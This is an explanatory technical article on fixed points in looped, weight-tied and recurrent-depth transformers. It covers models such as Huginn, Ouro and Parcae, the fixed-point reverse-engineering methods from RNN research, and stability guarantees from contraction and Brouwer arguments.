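# Fixed points in looped, weight-tied and recurrent-depth transformers

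## Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer is a neural network that passes its data through one block of layers several times. An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes the data once through a longer stack of layers, each with its own weights. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced the looped version, and since 2025 several groups have trained looped language models with billions of parameters. Repeating one function makes the computation an iterated map, which can have a fixed point, a state that another pass through the block leaves unchanged.

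Most reasoning models do extra work by writing out intermediate steps as text that people can read (a "chain of thought"), but a looped model can do extra work in hidden vectors that nobody can read directly. This matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their answers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, warn that moving this work into hidden vectors reduces both control and interpretability, and they want more research on keeping control before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

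### From tokens to layers

A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. A text of $n$ tokens with vectors of length $h$ becomes an $n \times h$ array of numbers. Each layer updates the whole array in two parts. The attention part lets tokens exchange information by computing, for each token, a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on those vectors. In a language model, this average includes only the token itself and earlier ones. The second part, a small feedforward network (MLP), processes each token's vector separately.

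Both parts add their output to the array instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call the running array the residual stream. Normalization steps rescale the vectors to keep their size under control. With normalization $n(\cdot)$ only at the entrance to each part, one layer computes

$$\hat X = X + \mathrm{Attn}(n(X)), \qquad X' = \hat X + \mathrm{MLP}(n(\hat X)).$$

After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

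An ordinary transformer computes $X_{i+1} = f_i(X_i)$, where $f_i$ is layer $i$ and each layer has its own weights. Weight tying means using the same weights at several depths. In the simplest case, $f_i = f$ for every $i$. This saves memory but not computation, because the network still executes every layer. It also makes depth independent of the parameter count, so the layers can be run more times after training than during it. In principle, tying need not restrict what a network can compute, because a weight-tied network can represent any deep network at the same depth if its width grows in proportion to that depth (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019, *Deep Equilibrium Models*).

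*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two views of a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. It can be seen as a compressed deep transformer or as a process that refines a hidden state step by step. Fixed points belong to the second view.

### The loop and its parts

Recent looped language models mostly loop only their middle layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a model named Huginn, and the notation they use for it fits most of the others:

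$$e = P(x), \qquad s_{i+1} = R(s_i, e) \;\; \text{for } i = 0, \dots, r-1, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of tokens. The prelude $P$ is a few layers that run once and produce the embedded input $e$. The recurrent block $R$ is the group of layers that repeats. It updates the latent state $s$, an array with one vector per token. For a given input, the function $s \mapsto R(s, e)$ is the loop map. After $r$ loops, the coda $C$ turns the final state into probabilities $p$. Like the prelude, it is a few layers that run once. Huginn has two layers in the prelude, four in the block and two in the coda, written (2, 4, 2). It has eight distinct layers, but with 32 loops it executes $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

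The embedded input $e$ enters $R$ at every loop, which is called input injection. Huginn concatenates $s_i$ and $e$, then applies a learned matrix that maps the result back to the length of $s_i$. Adding the two worked equally well in Geiping and colleagues' smaller models, but concatenation worked best at scale. They motivate input injection by comparing it to gradient descent, where each step uses the data to correct the current guess. If the data only set the starting guess, later steps would have nothing to correct it against.

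The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. Geiping and colleagues chose a random start and injection to encourage path independence, meaning that the loop reaches the same long-run behavior wherever it starts. During training they also draw the number of loops at random, with a mean of 32 and an occasional much larger value, so that the model does not depend on one count.

### Fixed points, starting from one number

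Suppose the latent state were a single number $h$ and the loop map were $h \mapsto 0.5h + 2$. Starting from 0, the iterates are 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, and so on. Starting from 10, they are 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75, and so on. Both sequences approach 4, which is a fixed point because $0.5 \times 4 + 2 = 4$.

To see why the loop is drawn there, push the state off the fixed point by a small amount $\delta$. One pass gives

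$$0.5(4 + \delta) + 2 = 4 + 0.5\delta,$$

so the disturbance halves. Ten loops shrink it to less than a thousandth of its size.

The constant 2 represents the injected input. If it is replaced with $b$, the fixed point moves to $2b$, so different inputs lead to different fixed points. Without the constant, the map becomes $h \mapsto 0.5h$. Iterating it takes every starting value to 0, which erases any information about the input that the starting value contained. This is a simplified version of the argument for input injection.

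A map can have a fixed point that nearby values don't approach. The map $h \mapsto 2h - 4$ also leaves 4 unchanged, but each loop doubles the distance from 4, so 4.1 becomes 4.2, then 4.4, then 4.8. The map $h \mapsto -0.5h + 6$ approaches 4 from alternate sides (0, 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75). The map $h \mapsto h + 2$ has no fixed point, and $h$ grows by 2 at each loop.

For a real model, a fixed point is a latent state $s^\star$ with $R(s^\star, e) = s^\star$ for the given input. The number 0.5 gives way to the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in each entry of the state changes each entry of the next state. Near the fixed point,

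$$R(s^\star + \delta, e) \approx s^\star + J\delta,$$

and after $k$ loops the disturbance is roughly $J^k\delta$. Along an eigenvector of $J$, a direction that the matrix only rescales, each loop multiplies the disturbance by the corresponding eigenvalue. The spectral radius $\rho(J)$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. If it is below 1, small disturbances eventually die out. The word "eventually" matters, because with many entries in play a disturbance can grow for some loops before it shrinks.

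Huginn's vectors have 5,280 entries, so for a text of 100 tokens the state has 528,000 numbers and the Jacobian $J$ has about 280 billion. In practice, researchers multiply $J$ by chosen vectors without ever writing out the full matrix.

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) study stability using a simplified loop of this kind. They drop the nonlinear part of the block and keep $h_{t+1} = Ah_t + Be$. Setting $A = 0.5$ and $Be = 2$ gives the one-number example. They call $\rho(A)$ the "spectral norm", but their condition concerns eigenvalues, so the correct term is spectral radius. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector in one step, and it can exceed 1 even when the spectral radius is below 1. The two are equal in their model because $A$ is diagonal.

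A network with different weights at each layer has no fixed point in this sense, because it has no single map to iterate. Some state $z$ might satisfy $f_5(z) = z$, but the next layer applies a different function, $f_6$, which will generally change $z$. Adjacent layers in an ordinary transformer may well change the state only slightly, but this doesn't guarantee that later layers will do the same. Repeatedly feeding the network's output back in as input would turn it into a looped transformer.

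The definition applies to the whole block, not to each layer inside it. When Huginn's block is at a fixed point, all four of its layers can still change the state, as long as the changes cancel over a full pass.

### What different models loop, and when they stop

Dehghani and colleagues' universal transformer repeats a single layer, consisting of attention and a transition function, and learns when to stop. The stopping method comes from Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves devised for recurrent networks in 2016. At each step, a small classifier computes a halting probability from each token's vector. Once the sum of a token's probabilities crosses a threshold, the model copies that token's vector forward unchanged while the others continue, until all have halted or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) explains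 that this makes it possible to set a high maximum for hard inputs and still save computation on easy ones.

Halting seemed to work at first. On bAbI, a set of synthetic question-answering tasks, tokens averaged 2.3 steps when the answer needed one supporting fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from several sentences of context, the halting model averaged 8.2 steps and reached a perplexity of 142 (lower is better). Models with a fixed 8 or 9 steps got 202 and 239, so the number of steps alone does not explain the gain.

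Later papers report problems with learned halting. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites a successor method's inventors, who call Adaptive Computation Time "notably unstable", and describes a trend of leaving it out of universal transformers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests whether models can tell if one node of a graph can reach another. A universal transformer with learned halting barely increased its number of steps as the problems got deeper, and its performance fell to chance from 8 hops onward. The paper instead sets the number of loops from outside the model.

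The universal transformer adds a signal encoding the step number to the state at every step. This matters for fixed points because, strictly speaking, the map then changes from loop to loop. Geiping and colleagues tried giving their block the step number and found that this interfered with path independence and produced models that could not extrapolate to other loop counts.

Deep equilibrium models, from Bai and colleagues, don't set a number of loops in advance. Bai and colleagues observed that weight-tied networks often settle as depth increases, with each pass contributing less than the one before. They therefore define the output as the fixed point itself and use a numerical solver to find it. In *Implicit Language Models are RNNs*, Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 1.3 billion parameters and 207 billion tokens of text, iterating until the state approximately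 converges.

Researchers have also trained looped transformers on algorithmic tasks, where longer or harder instances need more steps. They hope the block will learn one step of a procedure, so that running more loops carries out more steps. Early results were mixed. Dehghani and colleagues trained on strings of 40 digits and tested on strings of 400. Their model copied 91% of characters correctly, compared with 53% for a standard transformer, but it copied only 35% of whole strings correctly. On the addition task, it got only 2% of whole strings right.

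In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) looped a four-layer language model between 1 and 12 times. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of total depth, whether the depth came from loops or from new layers. On their simplest reasoning tasks, depth from loops had 1.19 times the effect of depth from new layers. They also argue that loops can simulate a chain of thought.

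Among looped language models, researchers have examined Huginn, retrofitted Llama, Parcae and Ouro most closely for fixed points. The table follows Blayney and colleagues' summary of these models' designs. In the table, "part" means the attention or MLP component of a layer.

| Model | Parameters | Layers (prelude, block, coda) | Loops in training | Input injection | Normalization within a layer | State normalized after each loop |
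|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5B | (2, 4, 2) | mean 32 | yes, joined to the state | before each part, and on the residual stream after it | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | about 1B | (4, 6, 4) | mean 32 | yes, joined to the state | before each part | no |
| Parcae 770M | 0.77B | (6, 6, 6) | mean 8 | yes, by weighted addition | before each part | no |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4B | (0, 24, 0) | 4 | no | before and after each part, but not on the residual stream | yes |

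Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn from scratch on 800 billion tokens, which is expensive. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, start from a pretrained model instead. They drop the fifth and sixth of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, divide the other 14 among prelude, block and coda, add a matrix for input injection, and resume training while gradually increasing the number of loops. This is possible because residual connections make all layers read from and write to a shared space, so a block's output is a plausible input to the same block. But that output still differs from the inputs the block was originally trained on, and *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats this mismatch as a central problem of retrofitting.

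Looping can improve accuracy substantially. McLeish and colleagues converted another small model, TinyLlama, and trained it with a mean of 4 loops. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 25.6% with one loop and 52.0% with 32. The original TinyLlama scored 46.2% after training on the same data.

Parcae, from Prairie and colleagues, comes in sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. Earlier looped models often became unstable in training, so the team constrained the weights that carry the state from one loop to the next.

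Unlike the other models in this section, Ouro loops its entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, with no prelude, coda or input injection. The token embeddings are used only as the starting state. Zhu and colleagues began training with 8 loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they cut the number to 4 for the rest of the 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro also brings back learned stopping. At each loop, a gate outputs a probability of exiting, and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a user-chosen threshold. With all four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter version matches the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on BBH, a broad reasoning benchmark (71.0 for both), and beats it on MATH500, a competition mathematics benchmark (82.4 against 59.6). So looping can be very useful without input injection, at least over four loops, even though the one-number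 example makes injection look essential.

Two much smaller systems from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), apply loops to puzzles. Their recurrence is hierarchical, whereas Huginn loops a single block. The hierarchy may not matter much. McLeish and colleagues cite experiments by the ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known puzzle benchmark, in which HRM's reasoning performance depended only on its main loop. If so, HRM is close to Huginn, except that it cannot benefit from more loops than it had in training.

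### Recurrence over tokens and over depth

The word "recurrent" more often refers to classical recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a text one token at a time and update a state vector, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input at position $t$ in the text. In a looped transformer, the index instead counts passes over the same text. Dehghani and colleagues write that their model recurs over "consecutive revisions of the vector representations of each position".

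An RNN iterates along the token axis, where the map changes with every word, so one can look for a fixed point only by holding the input constant. A looped transformer iterates along the depth axis with the same input $e$ at every pass, so one can look for a fixed point for any text. Each pass can also attend to the vectors of the whole text so far, whereas an RNN stores all the information it keeps from earlier tokens in one vector of fixed size.

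Intermediate designs include the chunk-wise recurrence in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, which carries a state from one segment of text to the next. A single model can also recur over both tokens and depth. Schöne and colleagues write their model's state as $z_t^{(s)}$, where $t$ counts tokens and $s$ counts iterations toward the fixed point. They can iterate all tokens together, which suits training, or bring each token to convergence before starting the next, which suits generating text.

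The depth loop in their model also changes what the token loop can do. The base model, Mamba2, updates its state linearly from one token to the next. With 16 layers, it could track 32 shuffles of five objects but failed on longer sequences. The same kind of model handled up to 128 shuffles when iterated to a fixed point, because the update between tokens is then no longer linear.

Every looped language model also has an outer loop over tokens, since it generates text by appending one token and running again. Each new token extends $e$, which defines a new loop map with its own fixed points.

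## How fixed points are used to reverse-engineer recurrent networks

Fixed-point analysis comes from work on classical recurrent neural networks (RNNs). Training adjusts an RNN's weights until the network performs a task, but the weights don't show how. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) proposed finding the network's fixed points and studying its behavior around them. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like multiplication by a matrix, which is much easier to analyze.

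### The procedure

A recurrent network updates its state $h$ by $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$, where $x$ is the input. The analysis begins by holding the input at one value $x$. Sussillo and Barak set $x$ to zero when a network's inputs were brief pulses, to see what happened between pulses, and kept an input on if it stayed on throughout the task.

The next step is to minimize

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2,$$

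which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimizer starts from some state and adjusts it to reduce $q$, leaving the weights alone. Sussillo and Barak's own networks change continuously in time, so they use the state's speed instead of the size of a step, but the method is otherwise the same.

Minimizing $q$ finds saddles as well as attracting fixed points. Running the network until its state stops changing is simpler but finds only the attracting ones. A saddle attracts the state from most directions and repels it along one or a few. It can gather states from a large region and send each to one of two attractors, so saddles often implement a network's decisions.

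Because $q$ can have many minima, the optimizer must start from many states. Sussillo and Barak use states that the network visited while doing its task, which keeps the search in the relevant region but doesn't guarantee a complete list of fixed points. A complete list is possible in principle for networks of piecewise-linear units, because the state space splits into regions where the network is exactly linear, and one can solve for a fixed point in each. But 100 units of the simplest kind can create $2^{100}$ regions. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, showed that far fewer regions need to be checked when the weight matrix has low rank. With 100 units and rank 2, their formula gives at most 5,051 regions.

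The search often ends at states that are not quite fixed. For example, the one-dimensional map $h \mapsto h + h^2 + a$ has fixed points at $-0.1$ and $0.1$ when $a = -0.01$. When $a = 0.01$ it has none, but a state passing near 0 slows to steps of about 0.01, and $q$ has its minimum at 0. Sussillo and Barak call this a "ghost" of a fixed point. More generally, they keep all slow points, where $q$ is below some cutoff. In a 30-second task, a slow point can serve as a fixed point if the state takes far longer than 30 seconds to drift away from it.

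At each point $h^\star$ that survives, the analyst linearizes the network. Let $\delta$ be the displacement from $h^\star$ and $u$ the change in the input. Then

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\delta_t + J_{\mathrm{in}}u_t + c, \qquad c = F(h^\star, x) - h^\star,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian with respect to the state and $J_{\mathrm{in}}$ the Jacobian with respect to the input. At a fixed point $c$ is zero, and the approximation works once $\delta$ is small enough. At a slow point it works only in a ring-shaped zone, far enough out for $J\delta$ to exceed $c$ but close enough in for the curvature of $F$ not to matter much.

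The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $J$ then show which disturbances last and which die out. Finally, the analyst traces how the network moves between fixed points, for example by starting it close to a saddle and seeing which attractors it reaches.

Sussillo and Barak applied these methods to a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. Pulses on three input lines set the bits to $+1$ or $-1$, and the network had to hold each bit until the next pulse on its line. The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used a saddle to switch memories, they varied the strength of one pulse from zero to its normal value. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until it crossed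 to the other memory.

In 2018, Matthew Golub and David Sussillo released *FixedPointFinder*, a toolbox for the search, which now supports TensorFlow and PyTorch. Such tools automate the optimization, but users still have to judge where to set the cutoff for $q$. The library canns, which offers a similar search, defaults to a tolerance of $10^{-12}$, whereas Sussillo and Barak accepted slow points with $q$ up to $10^{-4}$ in one of their analyses.

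### An eigenvalue that remembers and one that forgets

Suppose the linearized state has two entries, $a$ and $b$, and each step computes

$$a' = a, \qquad b' = 0.5b.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. If an input raises $a$ by 1, $a$ stays 1 higher forever, so the input's effect is stored in $a$. The effect of an input on $b$ halves at every step and fades away. Every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point, and all other states move toward this line, which makes it a line attractor.

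For an eigenvalue $\lambda$ with absolute value below 1, the time constant $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$ is the number of steps in which a disturbance falls to about 37% of its size. When $|\lambda|$ is 0.5, $\tau$ is 1.4 steps; at 0.99 it is about 100, and at 0.999 about 1,000.

Now let $b$ feed into $a$:

$$a' = a + 0.5b, \qquad b' = 0.5b.$$

The eigenvalues and the line of fixed points are the same as before. But if an input raises $b$ by 1, $b$ adds $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$ to $a$ before it dies out. Each update leaves the sum $a + b$ unchanged, so a push of $(p, r)$ eventually moves the state along the line by $p + r$. The left eigenvector of $J$ for the eigenvalue 1 is $(1, 1)$, which computes this sum and so determines which inputs the system stores. The right eigenvector, $(1, 0)$, is the direction of the line, along which the system stores them.

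Changing one sign gives $a' = a - 0.5b$, and the left eigenvector becomes $(1, -1)$. A push of $(1, 1)$ now decays to zero through $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.25, 0.25)$, whereas with the plus sign it left a permanent change of 2. The push and the line are the same in both cases, but the outcomes can differ because both matrices are non-normal, meaning their eigenvectors are not at right angles.

### Lines that store evidence

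In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues found this mechanism in a trained network. They had taught monkeys to report either the direction or the dominant color of moving dots, depending on a cue. They then trained an RNN on a similar task and searched for its fixed points with the sensory inputs off.

For each cue, the fixed points lay roughly along a line with an attractor at each end, one for each choice. The state's position along the line recorded the evidence so far. Only one line existed at a time, because the cue stayed on as a constant input and changed the map.

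The network still had to ignore color when the cue was for motion. The color input moved the state along the line about as much as it did when color was relevant, but this movement reversed as the state relaxed. The left eigenvector, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, was at right angles to whichever input was irrelevant. The cue changed this vector's direction, which corresponds to the sign change in the two-variable example.

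The fixed points explain how the artificial network solves the task, but they don't show how the monkeys' brains do. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models to recordings from the monkeys. A model in which the cue changes the recurrent dynamics fit the recordings as well as one in which the cue subtly changes the inputs.

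A line attractor also appears in networks that read text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of RNN to classify reviews as positive or negative. They set the input to zero and accepted points where $q$, divided by the number of units, was below $10^{-8}$. For each kind of network, they found about 500 approximate fixed points lying near a line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state toward one end, words such as "horrible" pushed it toward the other, and neutral words had little effect.

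In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from beginning to end. In effect, the network was counting positive and negative words. The same explanation fit nearly all the combinations of architecture and dataset they tried.

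Counting was only part of the computation. A count ignores word order, so it cannot handle "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each review and found that accuracy dropped by about 4%, close to the level of a simple word-counting model. They then looked for words that changed how the network responded to the next word, such as "not" and "extremely". These words pushed the state off the line for 5 to 10 steps, during which the network processed words differently. Adding such effects to the word-counting model recovered more than 90% of the RNN's advantage.

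These excursions lay outside the two directions in which the state varied most, so they did not appear in the earlier plots. Analyzing the fixed points had revealed the main mechanism but not the corrections to it, which happen while the state is away from those points.

### What linearization can guarantee

The usual theoretical support for linearizing is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, cite for this purpose. For a map, it runs as follows. Let $F$ be smooth near a fixed point $h^\star$, and let its Jacobian $J$ there have no eigenvalue equal to zero and none with absolute value exactly 1. Then near $h^\star$ there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates $\varphi$ for which

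$$\varphi(F(h)) = J\varphi(h).$$

In the new coordinates, the nonlinear map is exactly its linearization. A fixed point with no eigenvalue of absolute value 1 is called hyperbolic.

This guarantee is weaker than the method needs. The change of coordinates can stretch space unevenly, so it preserves which nearby states approach the fixed point and which leave, but not how fast. For example, $\varphi(h) = h|h|$ turns $h \mapsto 0.5h$ into $h \mapsto 0.25h$, so the two maps are equivalent under the theorem. A change of coordinates can also turn a spiral into a straight approach. Time constants and directions therefore depend on the Taylor approximation, which gets worse with distance from the fixed point.

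The theorem also does not apply to an ideal line attractor, which requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The maps $h \mapsto h - h^3$ and $h \mapsto h + h^3$ both have a fixed point at 0 with derivative 1, so in both linearizations a small disturbance stays the same size. But a state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.099 and eventually approaches 0 under the first map, while under the second it moves to 0.101 and keeps growing. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem but write that it has not seemed to matter much in practice. This may be because the eigenvalues of trained networks only come close to 1. The sentiment networks' memory of about 1,000 words corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.999, to which the theorem does apply, though perhaps only in a very small region around the fixed point.

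The theorem does not cover slow points either. Sussillo and Barak defend linearizing around them, but Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reject this and object that the cutoffs for what counts as a slow point are subjective. They add that a region where linearization holds cannot contain two isolated fixed points, so no single linearization can describe a choice between two attractors.

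To avoid these problems, they fit a curve or curved surface that passes through a fixed point and attracts nearby states, then describe the motion along it with a polynomial. They applied this to a 100-unit network trained on Mante and colleagues' task. With the sensory inputs off, the part of state space that the network visited contained a single stable fixed point, which the state approached slowly along a curve. They interpret the supposed line of fixed points as this slow approach. With the inputs on, an unstable fixed point marks the boundary between two stable ones, and the relevant input determines the outcome by moving that boundary. Both analyses find one slow dimension but differ on which fixed points lie along it.

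Even a good linearization accumulates errors. In the sentiment networks, predicting one step with the linearization around the nearest fixed point gave an error of around 10%, and over many steps the predicted path diverged from the real one. Smith and colleagues avoid this by training the RNN together with its linear approximation and a second network that proposes the points to linearize around. The approximation can then follow whole trajectories, but the training also pushes the RNN toward behavior that linearization can capture, so the method doesn't solve the problem for a model that has already been trained.

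### The method's premises in a looped transformer

The procedure assumes that the network applies the same map at every step. This is true of looped transformers, as it is of RNNs, except for designs such as the universal transformer that also take the step number as input.

Fixed-point analysis also assumes a constant input, which fits looped transformers better than RNNs. An RNN that reads a review receives a new word at each step, so the map with zero input is not the one it applies while reading. The analysis of sentiment networks could still succeed because most words have little effect on the state. Sussillo and Barak left inputs that vary during the analysis to future work. A looped transformer with input injection receives the same input at every iteration, so the map being analyzed is the one the model iterates.

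Whether the state comes near the fixed points is less certain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this by starting their networks from states seen during the task and giving them no further input. The relative step size, $\lVert h_{t+1} - h_t \rVert / \lVert h_t \rVert$, approached zero within a few steps. A looped model may not run enough loops to get close, especially if it runs only four, as Ouro does. One can measure the same ratio across loops, but a small final step doesn't show that the informative part of the computation happened near the end.

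Linearizing around a fixed point can be informative even when the network's state stays far from it. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. The state circled far from any fixed point. The linearization at the fixed point inside each circle still had two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of their eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency in all 51 cases.

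The fixed points must also be few or form an orderly set. In the three-bit network, the same 26 points covered every possible sequence of pulses. But with input injection, each prompt has its own map and its own fixed points. The sine-wave network had a small version of this problem, since each of its 51 inputs defined a separate map, but those maps could be ordered by a single number, the input value. Prompts have no comparable ordering, and prompts of different lengths have states of different sizes. Explaining the computation would require describing how the fixed points move as the prompt changes, which is much more work than listing them.

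Ouro has no input injection, so all prompts of a given length share one map. They could in principle also share its fixed points, if the state gets near them in the few loops Ouro runs.

Finally, a readable explanation needs few dimensions. In the sentiment networks, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. The number depends on the task. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how, in RNNs that sort text into $N$ categories, the attractors form a shape with $N - 1$ dimensions, such as a line for two categories and a triangle for three. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with higher-dimensional ones. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and a looped model's latent state grows with every token of the text. Because attention connects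 the tokens, a single eigenvector of the Jacobian can spread over many of them and have no obvious meaning for any one.

Eigenvalues near 1 also need a different interpretation in looped transformers. An RNN receives each word once, so it needs directions with eigenvalues near 1 to retain that information. Huginn doesn't need them for this because it receives the prompt again at every loop. In Huginn, a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 would preserve part of the random starting noise, violating path independence. If the injected input also pushed along that direction, a linear loop would never settle, just as $h \mapsto h + 2$ never does. Ouro, however, has to keep the relevant information from decaying for at least four loops.

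## When a looped transformer has a stable fixed point

Gradient descent on a least-squares problem is a loop that one can solve by hand. The problem is to find the vector $z$ that minimizes $\tfrac12\lVert Mz - y\rVert^2$. Writing $A = M^\top M$ and $b = M^\top y$, each step computes

$$z \mapsto z - \eta(Az - b),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The vector $b$ enters at every step, like the embedded input in a looped transformer. Let $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$, $b = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 1$. The two entries of $z$ then update separately:

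$$z_1 \mapsto 1, \qquad z_2 \mapsto 0.9z_2 + 1.$$

The fixed point is $(1, 10)$. Each loop multiplies the error in the first entry by 0 and the error in the second by 0.9. Starting from zero, the first entry is exact after one loop, while the second takes 44 loops to come within 1% of its final value.

### Four separate claims

People who call a loop stable may mean that its state stays bounded, that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, or that iteration reaches it. Small changes to the example make some of these claims true and others false.

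The fixed points are the solutions of $Az = b$, so they don't depend on the step size $\eta$. But with $\eta = 2$, the first entry follows $z_1 \mapsto 2 - z_1$ and alternates between 0 and 2, so the loop never reaches the fixed point, even though the state is bounded and the fixed point is unique. With $\eta = 2.5$, the first entry runs 0, 2.5, −1.25, 4.375 and oscillates with growing amplitude, so the state is unbounded.

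With $\eta = 1$ again, replacing the 0.1 in $A$ with 0 makes the second entry's update $z_2 \mapsto z_2 + 1$, which has no fixed point. If the second entry of $b$ is also 0, $z_2$ never changes, and every state $(1, z_2)$ is a fixed point. The loop reaches one of them immediately, but the starting state determines which.

### Banach's and Brouwer's theorems

Banach's fixed-point theorem settles all four claims at once. It requires a number $q < 1$ such that

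$$\lVert F(x) - F(y)\rVert \le q\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for every pair of states $x$ and $y$. A map $F$ with this property is a contraction, and the smallest $q$ that works is its Lipschitz constant. A contraction has exactly one fixed point $h^\star$, and iteration reaches it from any starting state, with

$$\lVert h_k - h^\star\rVert \le q^k\lVert h_0 - h^\star\rVert.$$

The proof uses the fact that each step is at most $q$ times as long as the one before, so the lengths of the remaining steps have a finite sum. This also means that the distance to the fixed point is at most the length of the next step divided by $1 - q$. For $q = 0.9$, that distance can be ten times the length of the next step.

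In *Fixed-Point RNNs*, Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) iterate a recurrent layer in depth and design the loop to satisfy this condition. They warn that, without constraints, fixed points might not exist or might be unstable. They prove that the loop is a contraction if two of its matrices have spectral norm below 1 and do not depend on the input.

Showing that a transformer block is a contraction is much harder. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) derives a sufficient condition for a loop of single-head attention with the input added at every pass. The derivation assumes that the whole state and the whole input each have norm at most 1, and that the matrix producing the attention output has norm at most 0.5. But normalization typically gives even a single vector of 1,000 entries a norm of about 32.

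A loop can settle even when it fails Banach's condition. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, tested this on an eight-unit network with a single adjustable gain. Banach's theorem guaranteed convergence for gains below 0.117, but the loop settled for gains up to 0.25. From 0.30 upward, it wandered without settling. The theorem's limit was lower because it uses the nonlinearity's steepest slope anywhere, and the slope near the fixed point was gentler.

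Brouwer's theorem applies to any continuous map that sends a closed ball into itself, but it guarantees only that the map has at least one fixed point in that ball. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. The map may have more than one fixed point, and iterating it may not approach any of them.

### What a carry below 1 guarantees

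Prairie and colleagues write the update of a looped model as

$$h_{t+1} = \bar A h_t + \bar B e + \bar{\mathcal R}(h_t, e),$$

where $\bar{\mathcal R}$ contains the attention and MLP parts. Buehlmaier calls the first term the carry, because it is the fraction of the old state that the loop keeps. If a model injects its input by adding it to the state, the carry is 1. If it concatenates the two and multiplies by a learned matrix, training can push the carry anywhere. In Prairie and colleagues' tests of such a matrix, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while those that trained successfully kept it below 1.

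Parcae makes $\bar A$ diagonal and computes each entry as

$$\bar A_i = \exp(-\Delta_i e^{\lambda_i}),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a learned number and $\Delta_i$ a positive learned step size. The result lies between 0 and 1 whatever value $\lambda_i$ takes. With $\lambda_i = 0$ and $\Delta_i = 1$, for example, the carry is about 0.37. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates that Prairie and colleagues tried. The unconstrained baseline did so only at the lowest, and a version that also normalized the residual stream managed the lowest two.

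These results concern training, and the stability analysis behind the constraint drops $\bar{\mathcal R}$ altogether. Buehlmaier works out what the constraint implies for the complete map, using a small variant of Parcae with LayerNorm in front of each part of the block. LayerNorm limits the size of the vectors that attention and the MLP receive, so their combined update can never exceed some size $B$. If $\rho < 1$ is the largest entry of the carry, then

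$$\lVert h_{t+1}\rVert \le \rho\lVert h_t\rVert + B.$$

A state with norm at most $B/(1-\rho)$ therefore stays within that limit, and larger states shrink toward it. The map sends the ball of that radius into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Both results hold for any weights.

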